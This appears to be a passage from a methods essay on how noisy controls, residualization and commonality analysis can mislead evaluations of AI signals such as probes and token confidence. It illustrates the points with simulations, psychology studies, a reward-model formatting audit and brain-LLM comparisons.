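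Measuring the focal signal and outcome more reliably can raise the false-positive rate if the control stays noisy. Sorjonen and colleagues ran simulations with 500 observations, a control with a reliability of 0.4, and a focal signal and outcome with reliabilities of 0.8. The estimated false-positive rate was 78%. The same set-up implies a rate of about 29% if the focal signal and outcome also have reliabilities of 0.4. Suppose an evaluator estimates success rates from 50 sampled answers per question instead of 5, and trains the probe on more data. Both steps are good practice, but if token confidence still comes from a single run, they make a false contribution from the probe more likely to reach statistical significance.

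### Two measures, both significant or only one

Westfall and Yarkoni also calculated how often two noisy measures of one construct are both significant in the same regression, a result researchers tend to read as evidence of two constructs. With reliabilities of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.5 between construct and outcome, the rate passes 65% by 300 observations and 99% by 1,000. So in an evaluation with thousands of questions, we should expect to find that a probe and token confidence "each contribute" even if both measure the same construct.

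If only one measure is significant, researchers may instead claim that it is the better one. Westfall and Yarkoni's example is a new shame questionnaire, whose developers argued for it partly because it predicted depressive symptoms in a regression where an older questionnaire did not. This reasoning is faulty even with perfect measurement. Suppose two signals have the same true coefficient, and each has a 50% chance of being significant. If the two results were independent, exactly one signal would be significant half the time. This happens more often when the signals are positively correlated, because when one coefficient is overestimated, the other tends to be underestimated. Westfall and Yarkoni found that the error rate typically peaks between 50% and 65%, then declines in very large samples because both signals become significant.

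The evaluator should test the difference between the two coefficients directly. Even this test does not show whether one signal measures a better construct or just measures the same construct better. In the earlier example, the two signals differed only in reliability, yet their standardized coefficients were 0.48 and 0.21. With a large sample, the test would show convincingly that 0.48 is bigger.

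### Independent noise in one signal or in both

The direction of the bias depends on where the noise is. Consider again a probe that measures how familiar a topic is to the model, and token confidence as a measure of how easy the question is. Let the constructs correlate at 0.9, let each have a variance of 1, and let easiness have a coefficient of 1 in predicting success. A noisy signal has a reliability of 0.8, and its errors are independent of everything else. The probe's coefficient then approaches these values:

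| Noisy signal | If familiarity has a true coefficient of 0 | If familiarity has a true coefficient of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 |
| Token confidence only | 0.51 | 1.51 |
| Probe only | 0 | 0.43 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.88 |

Noise in token confidence alone adds 0.51 in either case because the control fails to remove that much confounding. Noise in the probe alone doesn't create a false contribution, but it reduces the estimate of a real one by more than half. A positive result would then underestimate familiarity's contribution, and a small coefficient would be weak evidence of how much familiarity matters.

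When both signals are noisy, the two errors bias familiarity's estimated coefficient in opposite directions. In this example, the estimate is too high if the true coefficient is below about 0.72 and too low if it is above. The evaluator can't tell from the regression alone whether the estimate is too high or too low.

The bias can reverse the sign of a real relationship. Brunner and Austin simulated 500 observations with a control of reliability 0.5, a focal signal of reliability 0.95 and constructs correlating at 0.9. The confounder's coefficient was 1, and the focal construct's was negative. As the focal construct's true coefficient rose from about −0.76 toward 0, the regression increasingly often gave the focal signal a significantly positive coefficient. In a large sample, a true coefficient of −0.5 comes out at about +0.24. Evaluators who made this mistake with a probe would report that,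 among equally easy questions, higher scores go with more success, when they actually go with less.

### Errors that the probe shares with token confidence

So far we have assumed that the errors are independent, but evaluators often compute both signals from the same model run. If the model happens to phrase an answer oddly, the probe score and token confidence may both fall even though the question is no harder. Repeated runs can show how strongly such errors correlate.

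Brunner and Austin's general formula covers this case. When the probe's construct has no influence of its own, its coefficient approaches

$$b_X \to \beta_2\,\frac{\mathrm{cov}(T_1,T_2)\,\mathrm{var}(E_Z) - \mathrm{var}(T_2)\,\mathrm{cov}(E_X,E_Z)}{D},$$

where $D = \mathrm{var}(X)\,\mathrm{var}(Z) - \mathrm{cov}(X,Z)^2$ is positive. If the constructs correlate positively, a positive error covariance lowers both the numerator and $D$. The false contribution can therefore grow or shrink, and it turns negative if the numerator falls below zero.

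The numerator can change sign because residualizing subtracts a single multiple of $Z$ from $X$, and that multiple applies to both the true scores and the errors. When the errors are independent, the multiple is too small to remove all the confounding. Shared error increases it, because token confidence then also predicts the probe's errors. The subtraction removes the right amount if the errors have the same slope as the true scores, and too much if their slope is steeper. For two signals with equal reliabilities and constructs of equal variance, the bias is zero when the errors correlate as strongly as the constructs do, which an evaluator can hardly count on.

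The effect on the *control's* coefficient can be stranger. Return to the example where both signals measure only easiness, with reliabilities of 0.8 for the probe and 0.6 for token confidence, and a correlation of 0.7 between easiness and success. Now let their errors correlate:

| Correlation between errors | Correlation of $X$ and $Z$ | Standardized coefficient of $X$ | Standardized coefficient of $Z$ |
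|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.82 | −0.21 |

We can check the last row by hand. The errors have standard deviations of $\sqrt{0.2}$ and $\sqrt{0.4}$, so a correlation of 0.8 gives them a covariance of 0.226. Adding this to the 0.693 that comes from easiness gives a correlation of 0.919 between the signals. The signals still correlate with success at 0.626 and 0.542, so

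$$b_Z = \frac{0.542 - 0.626 \times 0.919}{1 - 0.919^2} \approx -0.21.$$

Token confidence gets a negative coefficient even though it is only a noisy measure of the same construct and correlates positively with success. Statisticians call this suppression. The regression uses token confidence mainly to estimate the probe's error and subtract it, which also raises the probe's coefficient from 0.63 without any control to 0.82.

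Shared noise is enough to explain the negative coefficient on token confidence. An evaluator might still interpret it as evidence of overconfidence, because among answers with the same probe score, those with higher token confidence are less often right. With 10,000 questions, the coefficient would have a t-statistic of about −11, even though adding token confidence only raises $R^2$ from 0.392 to 0.399.

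The less reliable signal gets the reversed sign. If we swap the reliabilities, the probe gets the coefficient of −0.21. The evaluator would then be wrong about the construct again, concluding that the probe adds nothing useful beyond token confidence, or even that it measures something harmful to success.

Errors can also correlate negatively. Brunner and Austin imagine people who exaggerate how much they exercise and under-report how many snacks they eat. If the underlying constructs correlate positively, a negative error correlation cannot cancel the false contribution and can increase it. Yu, Zoh and colleagues write in *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* (2024) that once errors correlate with important factors in the model, nobody can predict the bias without specifying how the errors are related.

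### Errors shared with the outcome

An error that the probe shares with the outcome creates a false contribution even when the control is perfect. This can happen when the evaluator reads the probe while the model is generating the same answers that determine the success rate. A lucky start to an answer might raise both the probe score and the chance of success, without making the question any easier.

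In the single-construct example, this luck would add 0.05 to the correlation between probe and success if the probe's error had a correlation of only about 0.16 with the part of success that easiness doesn't explain. The probe's coefficient would then rise from 0.48 to 0.58 when the control is token confidence with a reliability of 0.6, and from zero to 0.25 when the control is a perfect measure of easiness. Improving the control therefore cannot remove this contribution.

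Whether the contribution counts as false depends on the claim. A monitor judging a particular answer can use the luck in that answer, since it does predict whether the answer is right. But an evaluator who claims that the probe identifies questions the model can answer needs a contribution that remains when fresh answers determine the outcome.

If token confidence shares error with the outcome and the probe doesn't, the bias reverses and lowers the probe's coefficient. For example, the evaluator might read the probe before the model starts writing but compute token confidence from the answers being graded. Adding the same 0.05 to the correlation between token confidence and success reduces the probe's coefficient from 0.48 to 0.41.

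### When a null result is informative

Suppose controlling for token confidence, a noisy measure of how easy a question is, reduces the probe's coefficient to zero. If the errors are independent and easier questions tend to have both higher probe scores and more success, the noise pushes the coefficient up. A better measure of easiness would have lowered it further, so a coefficient of zero is good evidence against the claim that the probe has a contribution of its own.

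This argument requires a precise estimate. In Kirin's stricter comparison, for example, the interval for the hidden states' gain in AUROC included both zero and a substantial gain. The argument also requires a reasonably reliable probe, because noise in the probe makes any real contribution look smaller. Error shared by the two signals, or by token confidence and the outcome, can also hide a contribution.

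The false contribution changes sign when the confounder biases the result against the claim. For example, an evaluator may want to show that longer reasoning helps a model that writes more when a question is hard. Difficulty then makes longer reasoning look less useful than it is. If the evaluator controls for a noisy measure of difficulty and still finds that longer reasoning predicts success, the result is conservative, since a perfect control would make the coefficient larger. A coefficient of zero would be uninformative, because the difficulty that the noisy measure misses could be cancelling out a real benefit.

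Evaluators can often tell which case they are in by comparing the coefficient before and after adding the control. With one control and independent errors, the estimate lies between the uncontrolled coefficient and the one a perfect control would give, so a better control would move it further in the same direction. In the single-construct example, the probe's standardized coefficient falls from 0.63 to 0.48 when we add token confidence, and a perfect measure of easiness would take it to zero. The comparison doesn't show how much further the coefficient would move, because that depends on the control's reliability.

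With several noisy controls, even the sign of the false contribution is uncertain. Brunner and Austin call the pattern complex because many of the parameters can diminish or magnify the effects of others. An evaluator who adjusts for token confidence, answer length and topic at once can't assume that the remaining bias has the same sign as it would with any one of those controls alone.

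## What is left of a signal after another has been subtracted from it?

A probe score residualized on token confidence is a new variable. It has no linear relation to the recorded token confidence, but its reliability and meaning differ from the original score's. Even if earlier research showed that the probe score tracks what a model knows, evaluators still have to show that the residual does too.

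### The reliability of a residual

Subtraction usually makes a signal noisier. To see by how much, put the probe score $X$ and token confidence $Z$ on scales with variance 1. Let $r$ be their correlation and $a$ and $c$ their reliabilities, and assume that their errors are independent. The residual is $X - rZ$, with a variance of $1 - r^2$. The probe's own error contributes $1-a$ to that variance, and the error in token confidence contributes $r^2(1-c)$. The rest is true-score variance, so

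$$\text{reliability of the residual} = \frac{a + cr^2 - 2r^2}{1 - r^2}.$$

| Correlation of $X$ and $Z$ | Residual's reliability if $a = c = 0.8$ | Residual's reliability if $a = c = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.54 |

If a probe's score and token confidence each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.7, subtracting the part of the probe's score that token confidence predicts leaves a residual with a reliability of only 0.42. Noise makes up 58% of the residual's variance, and a third of that noise came from token confidence. Another 37% is true score that the probe doesn't share with token confidence, and the last 5% is shared true score that the subtraction missed. The loss is so large because, with independent errors, the signals share only true score, so the subtraction removes true score but none of the probe's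 noise.

*The Perils of Partialling* (Lynam, Hoyle and Newman, 2006) gives a simpler formula, which matches the one above when the control contains no error. For two scales with reliabilities of 0.8 that correlate at 0.75, the simpler formula gives a residual reliability of 0.54. Accounting for the control's error as well lowers that to 0.29.

An unreliable residual makes a null result hard to interpret. With a reliability of 0.42, a residual can't correlate above about 0.65 with any outcome independent of its errors, however closely its true score tracks that outcome. But a residual can also be repeatable without measuring a separate property. In the earlier example, where the probe and token confidence both measured only how easy a question is, with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the residual has a reliability of 0.25. That repeatable quarter of its variance comes entirely from easiness,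 which the evaluator was trying to remove.

The formula also fails when the two signals share error, as they may if they come from the same model run. Subtraction then cancels some of the noise. If the errors in the 0.42 example correlate at 0.5 and everything else in the formula stays the same, the residual's reliability is 0.69. *Convergent Validity of Variables Residualized by a Single Covariate* (Nimon, 2013) used simulations to compare several ways of estimating how well a residual correlates with another variable. Correcting for noise while ignoring shared error did worse than every other method, including no correction, and sometimes gave correlations above 1.

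### What does the residual measure?

Lynam, Hoyle and Newman object to partialling (the general term for removing one variable's overlap with another) partly because of noise, but mainly because researchers no longer know which construct they are studying. They demonstrated this with data from 696 men in a minimum-security prison, using pairs of scales that psychologists routinely partial from each other.

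One pair of scales measures proactive aggression, which is unprovoked and aimed at some gain, and reactive aggression, which responds to a provocation. The scales correlate at 0.80, and each has a reliability of 0.89. Lynam and colleagues estimated how each scale relates to a set of personality measures, first alone and then controlling for the other scale. They compared the resulting patterns using a similarity coefficient that equals 1 for identical patterns. The similarity was 0.98 between the two raw scales but 0.02 between the two residuals. It was 0.41 between the raw proactive scale and its own residual, so the raw proactive scale behaved much more like the raw reactive scale than like the residual that researchers would normally still call "proactive aggression".

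Another pair comes from a widely used psychopathy checklist. Factor 1 covers callous and manipulative traits, and Factor 2 covers an impulsive, antisocial lifestyle. After partialling, 13 of Factor 1's 16 coefficients changed significantly. Its relation to neuroticism became significantly negative, as theories of psychopathy predict, but so did its relation to fearlessness, which many of those theories expect to be positive. Lynam and colleagues warn that researchers are tempted to pick the results that fit their theory from before and after partialling, and so describe a scale that doesn't exist. Factor 2 kept nearly its whole pattern after the same procedure, with a similarity of 0.98. The correlation between the two scales, 0.50 here, therefore isn't enough to predict how much partialling will change either one. Nimon notes that the change also depends on how strongly each scale relates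 to the outcome.

Knowing a field well doesn't seem to help much in predicting what a residual measures. *Perils of partialing* tested whether experts could predict how residualized measures, such as anxiety with depression removed, would correlate with basic personality traits, and overall they did poorly. An evaluator who names a residual "knowledge beyond confidence" is making the same kind of guess about a system whose internals are far less familiar than human anxiety.

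Hoyle, Lynam and colleagues (2023), in *The Questionable Practice of Partialing to Refine Scores*, go further and conclude that partialling is ill-advised with rare exceptions. They prefer to define and measure constructs so that partialling is unnecessary.

In *The Advantages of Partialling Perfectionistic Strivings and Perfectionistic Concerns*, Stoeber and Gaudreau (2016) defended partialling against A. P. Hill, who had applied Lynam and colleagues' critique to research on perfectionism. They argued that partialling is easy to understand as holding a variable constant. In their example, anxiety correlates at 0.10 with striving for perfection and at 0.50 with worrying about imperfection, and the two traits correlate at 0.50 with each other. The partial correlation between striving and anxiety, controlling for worry, is then −0.20. Both the 0.10 and the −0.20 describe something real. People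 who strive more are on average slightly more anxious, but of two people who worry equally, the one who strives more tends to be less anxious.

This is a good answer to the charge that partialling invents relations. We can interpret the coefficient without naming the residual, because it means that among questions with the same token confidence, those with higher probe scores succeed more often. But Stoeber and Gaudreau also claim that partialling leaves the predictor unchanged and removes variance only from the outcome, which is backwards. As the five-question example showed, getting the controlled coefficient requires residualizing the predictor but not the outcome.

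Their reading also holds only the recorded score constant, and two people with the same score on a noisy worry scale may not worry equally. Stoeber and Gaudreau accept that unreliable residuals could be a problem, but think the scales in their field are reliable enough, usually above 0.8. They report that the two traits correlate at up to about 0.6. At that correlation, two scales with reliabilities of exactly 0.8 leave a residual with a reliability of 0.575, which few psychologists would accept in a questionnaire.

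In practice, both sides want researchers to publish the plain correlations beside the partialled ones and to make clear which of the two a conclusion is based on.

### What residualizing does to a regression

Some researchers residualize a predictor on a control and then enter both into a multiple regression, believing that this makes the test stricter or solves the problem of overlapping predictors. Wurm and Fisicaro (2014), in *What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does*, found the practice in at least a dozen papers in three leading psychology journals in 2012. They showed that residualizing changes the result for the control but not for the residualized predictor.

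Wurm and Fisicaro used data on how long people take to read sentences. They predicted reading time from the number of words in a sentence and the number of new "arguments", roughly the things it introduces. The two predictors correlated at about 0.70. With both in the regression, each extra word added 0.317 seconds and each new argument added 0.664 seconds, though the effect of arguments was not statistically significant. Wurm and Fisicaro then replaced the word count with its residual. The coefficient for words stayed at 0.317, with the same standard error. The coefficient for arguments rose to 1.512 and became highly significant, because the regression now attributed everything the two predictors shared to arguments.

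The five-question example works the same way. The regression on the original signals was $Y = 20 + 5X + 5Z$. If we replace $X$ with its residual, it becomes $Y = 20 + 5X_{\text{res}} + 10Z$. The probe's coefficient is still 5, but token confidence's coefficient doubles to 10, the value it would have if the probe weren't in the regression. Wurm and Fisicaro describe such a coefficient as controlling for nothing, so an evaluator would be wrong to report the 10 as the effect of token confidence "controlling for the probe."

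Residualizing each predictor on the other doesn't help either. In the reading data, the two residuals correlate at −0.70, as strongly as the original predictors but in the opposite direction. Wurm and Fisicaro recommend an ordinary multiple regression on the original variables to measure what one predictor adds to another.

### Over-adjustment

In a basketball example that Wurm and Fisicaro also discuss, taller players get more rebounds, but the relation disappears after controlling for weight. This doesn't mean that height doesn't help. Tall players are heavy partly because they are tall, so subtracting weight from height removes some of the height. This is called over-adjustment. The control contains part of the construct, so subtracting it removes some of what the researcher wanted to measure.

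A noisy control causes under-adjustment, since it leaves some of the confounder in place. A single subtraction can do both. Suppose a probe score is the sum of two unrelated quantities, each with a variance of 1: how well the model knows the relevant facts ($K$) and how familiar it finds the wording of the question ($F$). The evaluator wants to measure knowledge and uses token confidence to remove familiarity. Token confidence may contain some knowledge as well, and it may contain noise:

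$$X = K + F, \qquad Z = F + gK + E_Z.$$

The table shows what remains after residualizing. It uses $g = 0.5$ when token confidence carries some knowledge and a noise variance of 0.75 when token confidence is noisy.

| What the evaluator subtracts | Knowledge left | Familiarity left | Correlation of the result with knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 0.71 |
| Familiarity, measured exactly | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
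| Familiarity plus noise | 100% | 43% | 0.84 |
| Familiarity plus some knowledge | 40% | −20% | 0.89 |
| Familiarity plus some knowledge and noise | 62.5% | 25% | 0.67 |

(The negative figure means that the subtraction overshot, so that more familiar wording now lowers the result.)

With either flaw alone, the residual still measures knowledge better than the raw probe score does, but with both flaws it measures knowledge worse. In the bottom row, the slope for predicting the probe score from token confidence is $1.5/2 = 0.75$. The subtraction therefore removes three quarters of the familiarity and three eighths of the knowledge, and adds three quarters of the noise in token confidence. The correlation with familiarity falls from 0.71 to 0.27, which looks like success, but the correlation with knowledge also falls. The most common check, that the residual no longer correlates with the control,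 passes in every row where the evaluator subtracted something.

Over-adjustment also makes null results less trustworthy. If token confidence partly reflects the knowledge that the probe is supposed to detect, a coefficient of zero for the probe might only mean that controlling for confidence removed the probe's signal.

### An audit in which the right answer was known

In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, Weon and Kang (2026) tested subtraction in a setting where they could check the result. They asked whether a reward model, which is trained to predict which of several answers people will prefer, rates computer code by its quality or its formatting.

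Weon and Kang took 353 short programming problems and prepared four solutions to each. One was correct and terse, and another was the same code with a single change that made it fail the problem's tests. The other two were copies of these with comments and a docstring (a description at the top of the code) added. Comments don't affect what code does, and Weon and Kang reran the tests on every version to make sure. This 2×2 design produced 1,412 solutions in which formatting and correctness were unrelated.

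The raw reward model ranked a terse correct solution above a commented buggy one only 50.7% of the time, no better than chance. When the correct solution was the one with comments, the model ranked it higher 61.5% of the time. Weon and Kang then residualized the reward on nine formatting features, including character count, comment density and whether there was a docstring.

| Effect on the reward | Raw | Residualized |
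|---|---|---|
| Adding comments to correct code | +0.083 | −0.041 |
| Adding comments to buggy code | +0.154 | +0.035 |
| Being correct, among terse solutions | +0.158 | +0.160 |
| Being correct, among commented solutions | +0.087 | +0.084 |

Subtraction lowered both formatting effects by about 0.12, to values statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the reward for correctness changed by less than 0.01. The terse correct solution now beat the commented buggy one 58.6% of the time. Weon and Kang claim only to have reduced the formatting effects, because the remaining uncertainty is too large to show that the effects were eliminated.

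The result is convincing mainly because of the design. Each formatting style was equally common among correct and buggy solutions, so the control could not contain information about correctness and over-adjustment was impossible. The features were also simple counts without random error. Few evaluations have either advantage, and an early version of this one lacked the first. The software that introduced the bugs also tidied the code's layout, so formatting alone could distinguish buggy from correct solutions with an AUROC of 0.638. Weon and Kang fixed this by passing every solution through the same tidying step.

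Controlling for length alone, the usual choice in methods such as length-controlled win rates, failed. The effect of adding a docstring grew from 0.08 to 0.62 on correct code and from 0.15 to 0.68 on buggy code. Longer solutions evidently tended to get lower rewards in this sample, so the correction raised the reward for solutions with docstrings to offset the added length, even though the reward model already gave docstrings higher rewards. The same model penalized a single bare comment line. A correction based on length cannot distinguish a docstring from an ordinary comment of the same size, and more flexible length curves also failed.

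Even the nine-feature correction worked only for the kind of edit used to fit it. On three other styles of comment, it overcorrected one effect, reduced another and amplified the third. Fitting it on two styles at once made the results on the remaining two worse. An evaluator who corrects for formatting in one test may therefore have removed the effect of only one kind of formatting.

Weon and Kang then deliberately broke the balance by selecting solutions so that correct ones were increasingly likely to have comments. They edited no text, and applied the same correction to three instruction-tuned language models acting as judges, which had shown no overall dependence on formatting. As the overlap between comments and correctness grew, formatting features went from explaining none of the variance in a judge's scores to explaining as much as 71%, because formatting now predicted correctness.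 When the overlap was complete, the correction reduced the rate at which judges ranked correct code above buggy code by 27 to 33 percentage points, although their raw scores were as accurate as before. A strong relationship between a signal and a control therefore does not prove that the control contaminates the signal, since both may reflect the construct.

### Agreement that rises on a slice and falls overall

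Most evaluators can't construct balanced pairs, so Weon and Kang also tried subtraction on existing data. Their main test used SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages in which human annotators marked the answers. The signal was an older model's score for how relevant a sentence is to a question. They controlled for surface features, including the words in the sentence, its length and how many words it shares with the question. They fixed the whole procedure before computing any relevance scores.

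They trained a predictor to find the answer sentences from a few surface cues alone, then selected the sentences it got wrong. Subtracting the surface component raised the AUROC for identifying answer sentences from 0.706 to 0.882 on those sentences, but lowered it from 0.932 to 0.836 across all 8,000.

The gain on the slice is much less impressive than it looks because surface features point to the wrong answer there by construction. Removing anything that correlates with them therefore tends to help, whether or not the relevance score was misusing them. Weon and Kang confirmed this in a simulation where the score contained no surface artifact. Subtraction still raised agreement on the slice from 0.903 to 0.987, while overall agreement fell from 0.973 to 0.748. When they evaluated the SQuAD result against labels from different annotators, the gain was 0.155 instead of 0.176. The gain therefore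 doesn't depend on reusing the same labels, but this check doesn't remove the selection effect.

No one could use the gain in practice either, because finding the slice requires knowing the right answers. Weon and Kang tried an observable substitute, the sentences that the surface predictor flagged as likely answers, but agreement on those sentences fell from 0.912 to 0.812.

Over-adjustment is the most plausible reason for the overall decline. A sentence that repeats a question's words is often relevant to it, so adjusting for word overlap removes some of the relevance signal along with a surface feature. Overall agreement also fell in seven other question-answering and sentence-comparison tests where results on the slice improved. Weon and Kang recommend reporting the change on the slice together with the overall decline, and never replacing the raw score with the adjusted one.

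### Mistakes in fitting the subtraction

Evaluators have to estimate the slopes they use for subtraction, often for many control features at once. A common mistake is to residualize on the full data before splitting it for cross-validation. The held-out questions then influence the values the probe trains on, so they are no longer a fair test. This hardly matters with one control and thousands of questions. But with 1,000 questions and 100 control features unrelated to the probe score, the regression would still remove about 10% of the score's variance by fitting chance patterns. Evaluators should estimate the slopes on the training questions and apply them unchanged to the held-out ones.

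Evaluators also need to keep related items together when they split the data. In the coding audit, random splitting often put a correct solution in the training set and its buggy twin, with identical formatting, in the held-out set. A predictor that saw only formatting then gave the held-out twin the training twin's label, which was wrong, and its AUROC fell to 0.398. Keeping all the solutions to a problem together gave exactly 0.500, as the balanced design implies. On a question-answering dataset, random splitting made the subtraction look more complete than it was. The residual's correlation with the surface predictor was 0.047 with random splitting, but 0.139 when each question's sentences were kept together.

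Subtraction can even add information about the confounder to a signal. Suppose a model reports its confidence as either 0 or 1, we grade the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5, and the slope for predicting confidence from difficulty is 0.1. Ignoring the constant, a question of difficulty 3 has a residual of −0.3 or 0.7, and a question of difficulty 4 has a residual of −0.4 or 0.6. Each possible residual belongs to only one level of difficulty, so the residual identifies the difficulty exactly, while the original signal revealed far less because it had only two values.

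The residual has no linear correlation with difficulty, so the standard check misses the leak. But a decision tree or neural network trained on the residual could predict success using only the difficulty information left in it, and the evaluator would attribute the result to stated confidence. Weon and Kang measured such a leak on a dataset of sentence pairs. They trained a flexible probe to recover the surface predictor's decision from the score they were auditing. The probe's accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.581 before the subtraction to 0.827 after it.

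A linear probe can't use such a leak on the data used to fit the subtraction, because any weighted sum of features that are uncorrelated with difficulty is also uncorrelated with difficulty. Evaluators who use a nonlinear probe can check for the leak by training the same kind of probe to predict difficulty from the residual.

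## What does commonality analysis add, and what does noise do to it?

Residualizing discards whatever two signals have in common. Commonality analysis, also called variance partitioning, reports this overlap. It divides the variance that a regression explains into a part unique to each predictor and a part that the predictors share. Suppose a probe score $X$ and token confidence $Z$ predict a success rate $Y$. The evaluator fits one regression on each signal and one on both, then combines the three $R^2$ values:

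$$U_X = R^2(X,Z) - R^2(Z), \qquad U_Z = R^2(X,Z) - R^2(X),$$

$$C = R^2(X) + R^2(Z) - R^2(X,Z).$$

$U_X$, the probe's "unique contribution", is the added $R^2$ from earlier sections. $C$ is the common part, which either signal could explain alone. The three parts add up to $R^2(X,Z)$, and $U_X + C$ is the $R^2$ of the probe alone.

A third predictor $W$, such as the confidence that the model states in words, raises the number of parts to seven. Each predictor has a unique part, each pair has a common part, and one part is common to all three. For example, the part that $X$ and $Z$ share with each other but not with $W$ is

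$$C_{XZ} = R^2(X,W) + R^2(Z,W) - R^2(W) - R^2(X,Z,W).$$

$k$ predictors give $2^k - 1$ parts, which is 15 for four predictors and 1,023 for ten. Researchers with hundreds of features therefore usually group them into two or three sets and divide the variance among the sets.

### One construct, three parts

Consider again the example in which the probe and token confidence both measure only how easy a question is. The probe has a reliability of $a = 0.8$, token confidence has a reliability of $c$, and easiness correlates with success at $\rho = 0.7$. Putting the correlations from that example into the definitions gives

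$$U_X = \frac{\rho^2 a(1-c)^2}{1-ac}, \qquad U_Z = \frac{\rho^2 c(1-a)^2}{1-ac}, \qquad C = \frac{\rho^2 ac(2-a-c)}{1-ac}.$$

| Reliability of $Z$ ($c$) | Unique to probe | Unique to token confidence | Common | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

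If both signals measured easiness perfectly, the common part would be 0.49 and the unique parts zero. With $c = 0.6$, the analysis attributes 0.12 to the probe alone and 0.02 to token confidence alone, and noise leaves another 0.08 unexplained. As token confidence becomes more reliable, the probe's unique part shrinks to zero and token confidence's grows to 0.10, because the probe is now the noisier measure. An evaluator could conclude from the second row that the probe detects something token confidence misses, and from the last row that the reverse is true.

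The split is still more informative than a single coefficient. The standardized coefficients for $c = 0.6$ are 0.48 and 0.21, which don't show how much the signals overlap. The split shows that token confidence could account for 69% of what the probe explains alone. An evaluator who sees this should be slower to claim that the probe measures a separate property. *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression* (Nathans, Oswald and Nimon, 2012) similarly warns against relying on standardized coefficients, since variance that predictors share may be assigned to only one predictor's coefficient.

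But the split can't distinguish noise from a real difference between constructs. Suppose the two signals measure, without error, two different properties that correlate at 0.69, and success equals $0.48X + 0.21Z$ plus a residual. The correlations among $X$, $Z$ and $Y$ are then the same as in the one-construct example with $c = 0.6$. The three parts are also the same, because they depend only on those correlations, but the probe's unique part, 0.12, is now genuine. Testing whether the unique part is significant doesn't help, because it is the same as testing the coefficient, and Westfall and Yarkoni showed that this test is unreliable in large samples.

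Adding predictors can create more false parts. If we add a stated confidence score that also measures only easiness, with a reliability of 0.5, all seven parts are positive. One of them, 0.09, is common to the probe and token confidence but not to stated confidence. An evaluator could easily mistake this part for knowledge that the model has but can't put into words.

### Negative common parts

A common part can be negative, which happens when two predictors explain more together than the sum of what they explain separately. People often draw the parts as overlapping circles, but circles can't show a negative part because an area can't be negative.

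Suppose again that prompt length shifts the probe score but has no relation to success. The probe correlates at 0.5 with both success and prompt length. The probe alone explains 0.25 of the variance in success, but the probe and prompt length together explain 0.33 because of suppression. The probe's unique part is 0.33, prompt length's is 0.08 and the common part is −0.08, so the probe's unique part is larger than the 0.25 it explains alone.

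A negative common part can also arise without measurement error. For the model that writes longer reasoning on hard questions, reasoning length and easiness might correlate at −0.4 with each other while each correlates at 0.3 with success. Each explains 0.09 of the variance in success on its own, but together they explain 0.30. The unique parts are 0.21 each, and the common part is −0.12.

Negative parts occur in real data. *Intelligence and Sensory Sensitivity as Predictors of Emotion Recognition Ability* reports a three-predictor analysis of scores on an emotion recognition test in which every common part involving gender was negative.

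A positive common part doesn't rule out suppression. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* gives the formula for a standardized coefficient with two predictors. If all the correlations are positive, the coefficient of $Z$ turns negative when $r_{XZ}$ exceeds $r_{YZ}/r_{XY}$. The common part turns negative only when

$$r_{XZ} > \frac{2\,r_{XY}\,r_{YZ}}{r_{XY}^2 + r_{YZ}^2}.$$

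In the one-construct example with $c = 0.6$, these thresholds are 0.87 and 0.99. In the earlier case where shared error gave token confidence a coefficient of −0.21, the signals correlated at 0.92, so the common part was still positive, at 0.29. An evaluator who looked only for negative common parts would have missed the suppression.

### Dividing up the overlap

Some methods divide the common part between the predictors so that each gets a single score. Dominance analysis measures how much $R^2$ each predictor adds to every subset of the others. Averaging these gains within each subset size and then across sizes gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. With two predictors, each gets its unique part plus half the common part.

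In the example with $c = 0.6$, the probe gets 0.26 and token confidence gets 0.16. If $c$ rises to 0.9, they get 0.20 and 0.25, so the ranking reverses even though both signals still measure the same construct. Pratt's product measure instead multiplies each predictor's standardized coefficient by its correlation with the outcome, which gives the probe 0.30 and token confidence 0.11 when $c = 0.6$. Nathans and colleagues warn that this measure can also be negative.

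They recommend reporting several measures, because importance has no single right definition and each measure suits a different question. This is sensible advice for describing a regression, but all these measures are calculated from the same observed correlations, so adding more of them doesn't show how much of a predictor's score is due to its reliability.

### Language models and brain recordings

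Researchers who compare AI models with the brain often use commonality analysis. Participants listen to stories in a scanner while researchers record activity in each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue. The researchers then predict that activity from a language model's hidden states for the same words. Good predictions don't show which information in the hidden states makes them possible, so researchers compare the hidden states with features they can interpret.

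*Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (Kolling and Toneva, 2026) compares hidden states from LLaMA2-7B with SCRIBE, a set of scores for 65 properties of a word's meaning in context, such as how much it relates to motion or to other people. It uses brain recordings of seven people listening to stories from the *Moth Radio Hour*. Averaged across the brain, on a story held out from training, LLaMA2-7B explained 0.039 of the variance, SCRIBE 0.028 and the two together 0.039. The common part was 0.028, which is 71% of what LLaMA2-7B explained and 98% of what SCRIBE explained. The unique parts were 0.011 for LLaMA2-7B and 0.0007 for SCRIBE.

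The large common part is good evidence that much of LLaMA2-7B's success in predicting brain activity involves information that SCRIBE also carries. The unique parts are harder to interpret. Kolling and Toneva point out that LLaMA2-7B had at least 256 words of context and SCRIBE only 10 tokens, so some of LLaMA2-7B's unique part may reflect longer context. SCRIBE is also an imperfect measure of meaning. Four language models produce its scores, which reach 75–81% of the highest agreement with human ratings that is possible given the noise in those ratings.

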